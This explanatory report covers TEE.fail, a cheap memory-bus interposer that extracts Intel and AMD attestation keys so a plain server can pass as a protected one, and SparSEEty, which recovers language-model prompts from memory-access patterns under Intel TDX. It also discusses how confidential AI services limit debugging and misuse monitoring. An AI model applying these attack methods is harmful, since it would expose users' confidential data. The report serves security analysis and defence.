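On 28 October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company published an attack on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments that also undermined Nvidia's. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. The researchers built it from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

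The attacker has to open the server to fit the device, and also needs control of the server's operating system. A malicious data-centre owner could do this, as could an employee with both kinds of access, but a remote intruder could not do it alone. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

#### Why encrypted memory still leaked

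The weakness is that these processors use deterministic encryption. In simplified form, the processor stores a value x at address a as

ciphertext = E(K, a, x)

The same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat at that address knows that the value was the same, even without the key K. Some calculations repeatedly read from a short table of known values, and in those calculations the repetitions can gradually reveal a secret.

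Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers did not have this weakness. An encryption engine can avoid it by mixing in a number that changes with every write, but it then has to store and check all those numbers. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel gave up the stronger protection to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

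#### Why a forged report is worse than a leaked message

The researchers recovered the key that Intel processors use to certify attestation reports. They took it from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on a recent AMD processor, even though AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

A leaked attestation key does more damage than a single message read from memory, because whoever has the key can sign a report for an ordinary computer that has no protection. The forger fills in the measurement of approved software and a public key of their own. When the receptionist's computer checks the report, the signature is valid and the measurement is on the list, so it encrypts the referral letter for the forger. The same happens to everyone who connects to the fake server. The forger needs no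 further access to the machine the key came from, and can set up any number of fake servers until Intel finds out which key leaked and cancels it.

The forum post says that the researchers signed a report with nonsensical measurements, and that it passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also ran a chat program without any protection while showing users a genuine Nvidia attestation borrowed from another computer. The forged Intel report made the borrowed attestation look as if it belonged to their machine, so they did not need to break Nvidia's chip.

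#### The chip makers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that physical attacks of this type are "out of scope". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and says AMD does not plan to provide a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

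Both companies had excluded physical attacks from their promises before TEE.fail. That exclusion is a problem for customers who bought the technology to keep data from a cloud company, because the cloud company controls the building that houses the servers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) points to exaggerated promises and misconceptions among both large and small companies that use the technology.

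Confidential computing still removes a great deal of risk for a customer of a large cloud company. Without it, an attacker who remotely takes over an administrator's account may be able to read the customer's data, whereas confidential computing means the attacker must also get a device into the right server in a guarded building. The protection is much weaker when the operator is unknown, as in some blockchain services that let anyone contribute a server and rely on attestation alone to guard against a dishonest owner.

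Chuang and colleagues report that some of these services now check that a server is in a known data centre, or accept only particular processors from an approved list. Apple's list of Google's machines serves a similar purpose, and Apple's rule about two independent companies should prevent a forged Intel report alone from fooling a user's device. Neither measure alone would stop someone inside a data centre from attaching a recorder to a genuine server on the list.

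Chip makers do fix flaws that they consider in scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that let an administrator redirect certain memory traffic on some recent processors and potentially tamper with a protected virtual machine. AMD rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10 and issued or scheduled updates. Users are protected only if the operator installs the updates, so a device should also check the processor's firmware version in the attestation report.

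### SparSEEty

SparSEEty, an attack published in August 2026, needs no physical access but applies to a narrower group of systems. These are language models that run at least partly on a server's main processor, inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, and skip unnecessary calculations to save time. A law firm that rents such a machine to run an open model on confidential documents could be affected.

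#### What the skipped calculations reveal

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. In one step, the layer adds up their contributions:

output = sum over i of (a_i × w_i)

Here a_i is the activity of neuron i for the current token, and w_i is a list of fixed numbers for that neuron. In some models, a_i is zero for most neurons. A fast program doesn't fetch w_i from memory when a_i is zero, because the result would be zero.

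The lists the program fetches therefore depend on the text. TDX hides the contents of memory, but a malicious hypervisor can still observe which areas the virtual machine uses. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) showed that these observations are enough to work out the prompt and the answer. For each token, they learned which of a small set of neurons were active, then looked for a token that would produce the same pattern.

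In principle, 15 neurons can distinguish 2^15 = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the vocabulary of the smallest models the researchers tested, but in practice several tokens can share a pattern. The researchers therefore used the model to rank the possible next tokens and chose the most likely one that matched the pattern. Attacks that use packet sizes narrow down the text in a similar way.

#### How much text it recovered

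Jo and colleagues tested five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and other texts. They measured success with BLEU, which scores how many short sequences of tokens match the original, where 1 means all of them do. When they watched 100 neurons, under 0.03% of the total, scores were above 0.95 for every model and every set of texts. Watching the neurons slowed the models by only 3.7% to 7.2%, and a customer could easily mistake that delay for a busy server.

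Errors in the recovered text can matter more than the scores suggest. In examples that used fewer neurons, the text was almost perfect but had the year 2001 instead of 1984, or September instead of November. An attacker would find a wrong date in a medical record or a contract just as plausible as the right one.

#### Which systems it doesn't reach

The attacker has to control the hypervisor and have a copy of the model. A copy is easy to get if the model is openly published, and adjusting the model privately gave little protection. Four of the five adjusted models still scored at least 0.98 when the researchers watched 200 neurons.

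The attack depends on the main processor skipping work, so it doesn't apply when a model runs entirely on graphics processors, as most large commercial models do. When the main processor handled only the less active half of the neurons, three models still leaked everything, but one scored just 0.03 even with 400 neurons under observation. Two of the five models did not naturally have many inactive neurons, so the researchers had to make the program ignore the weakest half of their neurons.

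Jo and colleagues did not test PCC. PCC uses TDX on Google's machines, but it runs its models on Nvidia graphics processors, and the attestation of the host software should expose a modified hypervisor. Using graphics processors doesn't remove every risk of this kind, because servers usually split a prompt into tokens on the main processor. Jo and colleagues cite another attack, TDXRay, that recovers text by observing this step.

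Operators can stop SparSEEty by turning off the shortcut, but some models then lose up to half their speed. They can also shuffle and encrypt the model file so that a hypervisor can't tell which area of memory belongs to which neuron. This slows the model less, though an attacker who can send their own prompts might work out the new arrangement. Prompt caches and speculative decoding also leak text because the server does less work for some texts than for others.

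Chip makers often exclude these leaks from their security guarantees too. AMD's *SNPeek*, a reply to a different study, describes the software side channels in that study as known behaviour that SEV-SNP does not promise to prevent. The company that writes the model server therefore has to deal with them.

### Who still has to be trusted

Users of all these services still have to trust the chip maker, which designs the isolation and certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. If it certified a false key, willingly or under a government order, a fake server could look genuine. Trail of Bits notes that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys in its own data centres, so PCC can't fully protect users from Apple. A false report is harder to produce in Google's data centres because two independent companies are involved.

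They also depend on the published code and on people who examine it. A public log proves that everyone received the same software, but that software can contain a mistake that nobody finds for years. Trail of Bits gives the example of LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that let one user of a machine read a language model's answers to another user. It affected Apple's chips but not Nvidia's. The guarantees also depend on the code on the user's own device, which decides whether to refuse a server. Apple writes that code, and a faulty update could skip the check.

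Finally, whoever controls the building can reach the hardware. Tamper switches, guards and lists of approved machines make an attack harder to carry out and easier to notice, but users can't verify any of them from a phone. A TEE also doesn't hide the size and timing of the encrypted packets sent to the server, which can reveal the topic of a chat.

### Debugging and misuse without the text

The operator can't debug its service by reading users' requests, which would be the easiest way. If PCC garbles the summary of a referral letter, an Apple engineer can't open the request to see what went wrong. She has to reproduce the fault with invented text on a test machine, which may not work because some faults appear only with unusual input. Trail of Bits warned before the launch that Apple's restricted logs might also make it impossible to notice data drift, which can make a model's answers worse.

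Misuse is harder to detect for the same reason. Anthropic's monitoring compares many requests from one account, but PCC deletes each request after answering it. Apple would struggle to keep even a running suspicion score for each user, with no text stored, because it designed the anonymous credentials so that it can't tell which requests came from the same person. It could still limit how many credentials each device receives, which would slow down an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts.

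A filter inside the isolated environment could check each request and report only yes or no, so that at most one bit about the request leaves the server. But if the operator publishes the filter with the rest of its software, attackers can test requests against their own copy without limit. If the operator keeps the filter secret, users can't be sure what it detects. An alert would also have to identify an account for the operator to suspend it, which would weaken the anonymity that PCC provides.

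Apple can accept these losses more easily than some other companies, because many of its AI features only summarise or rewrite a user's own text. A developer whose model can find and exploit software flaws would give up much more. The difference may shrink now that PCC also runs models that can operate other programs. If one of them does something harmful, Apple will have no transcript to examine, and the only record may be on the user's device.
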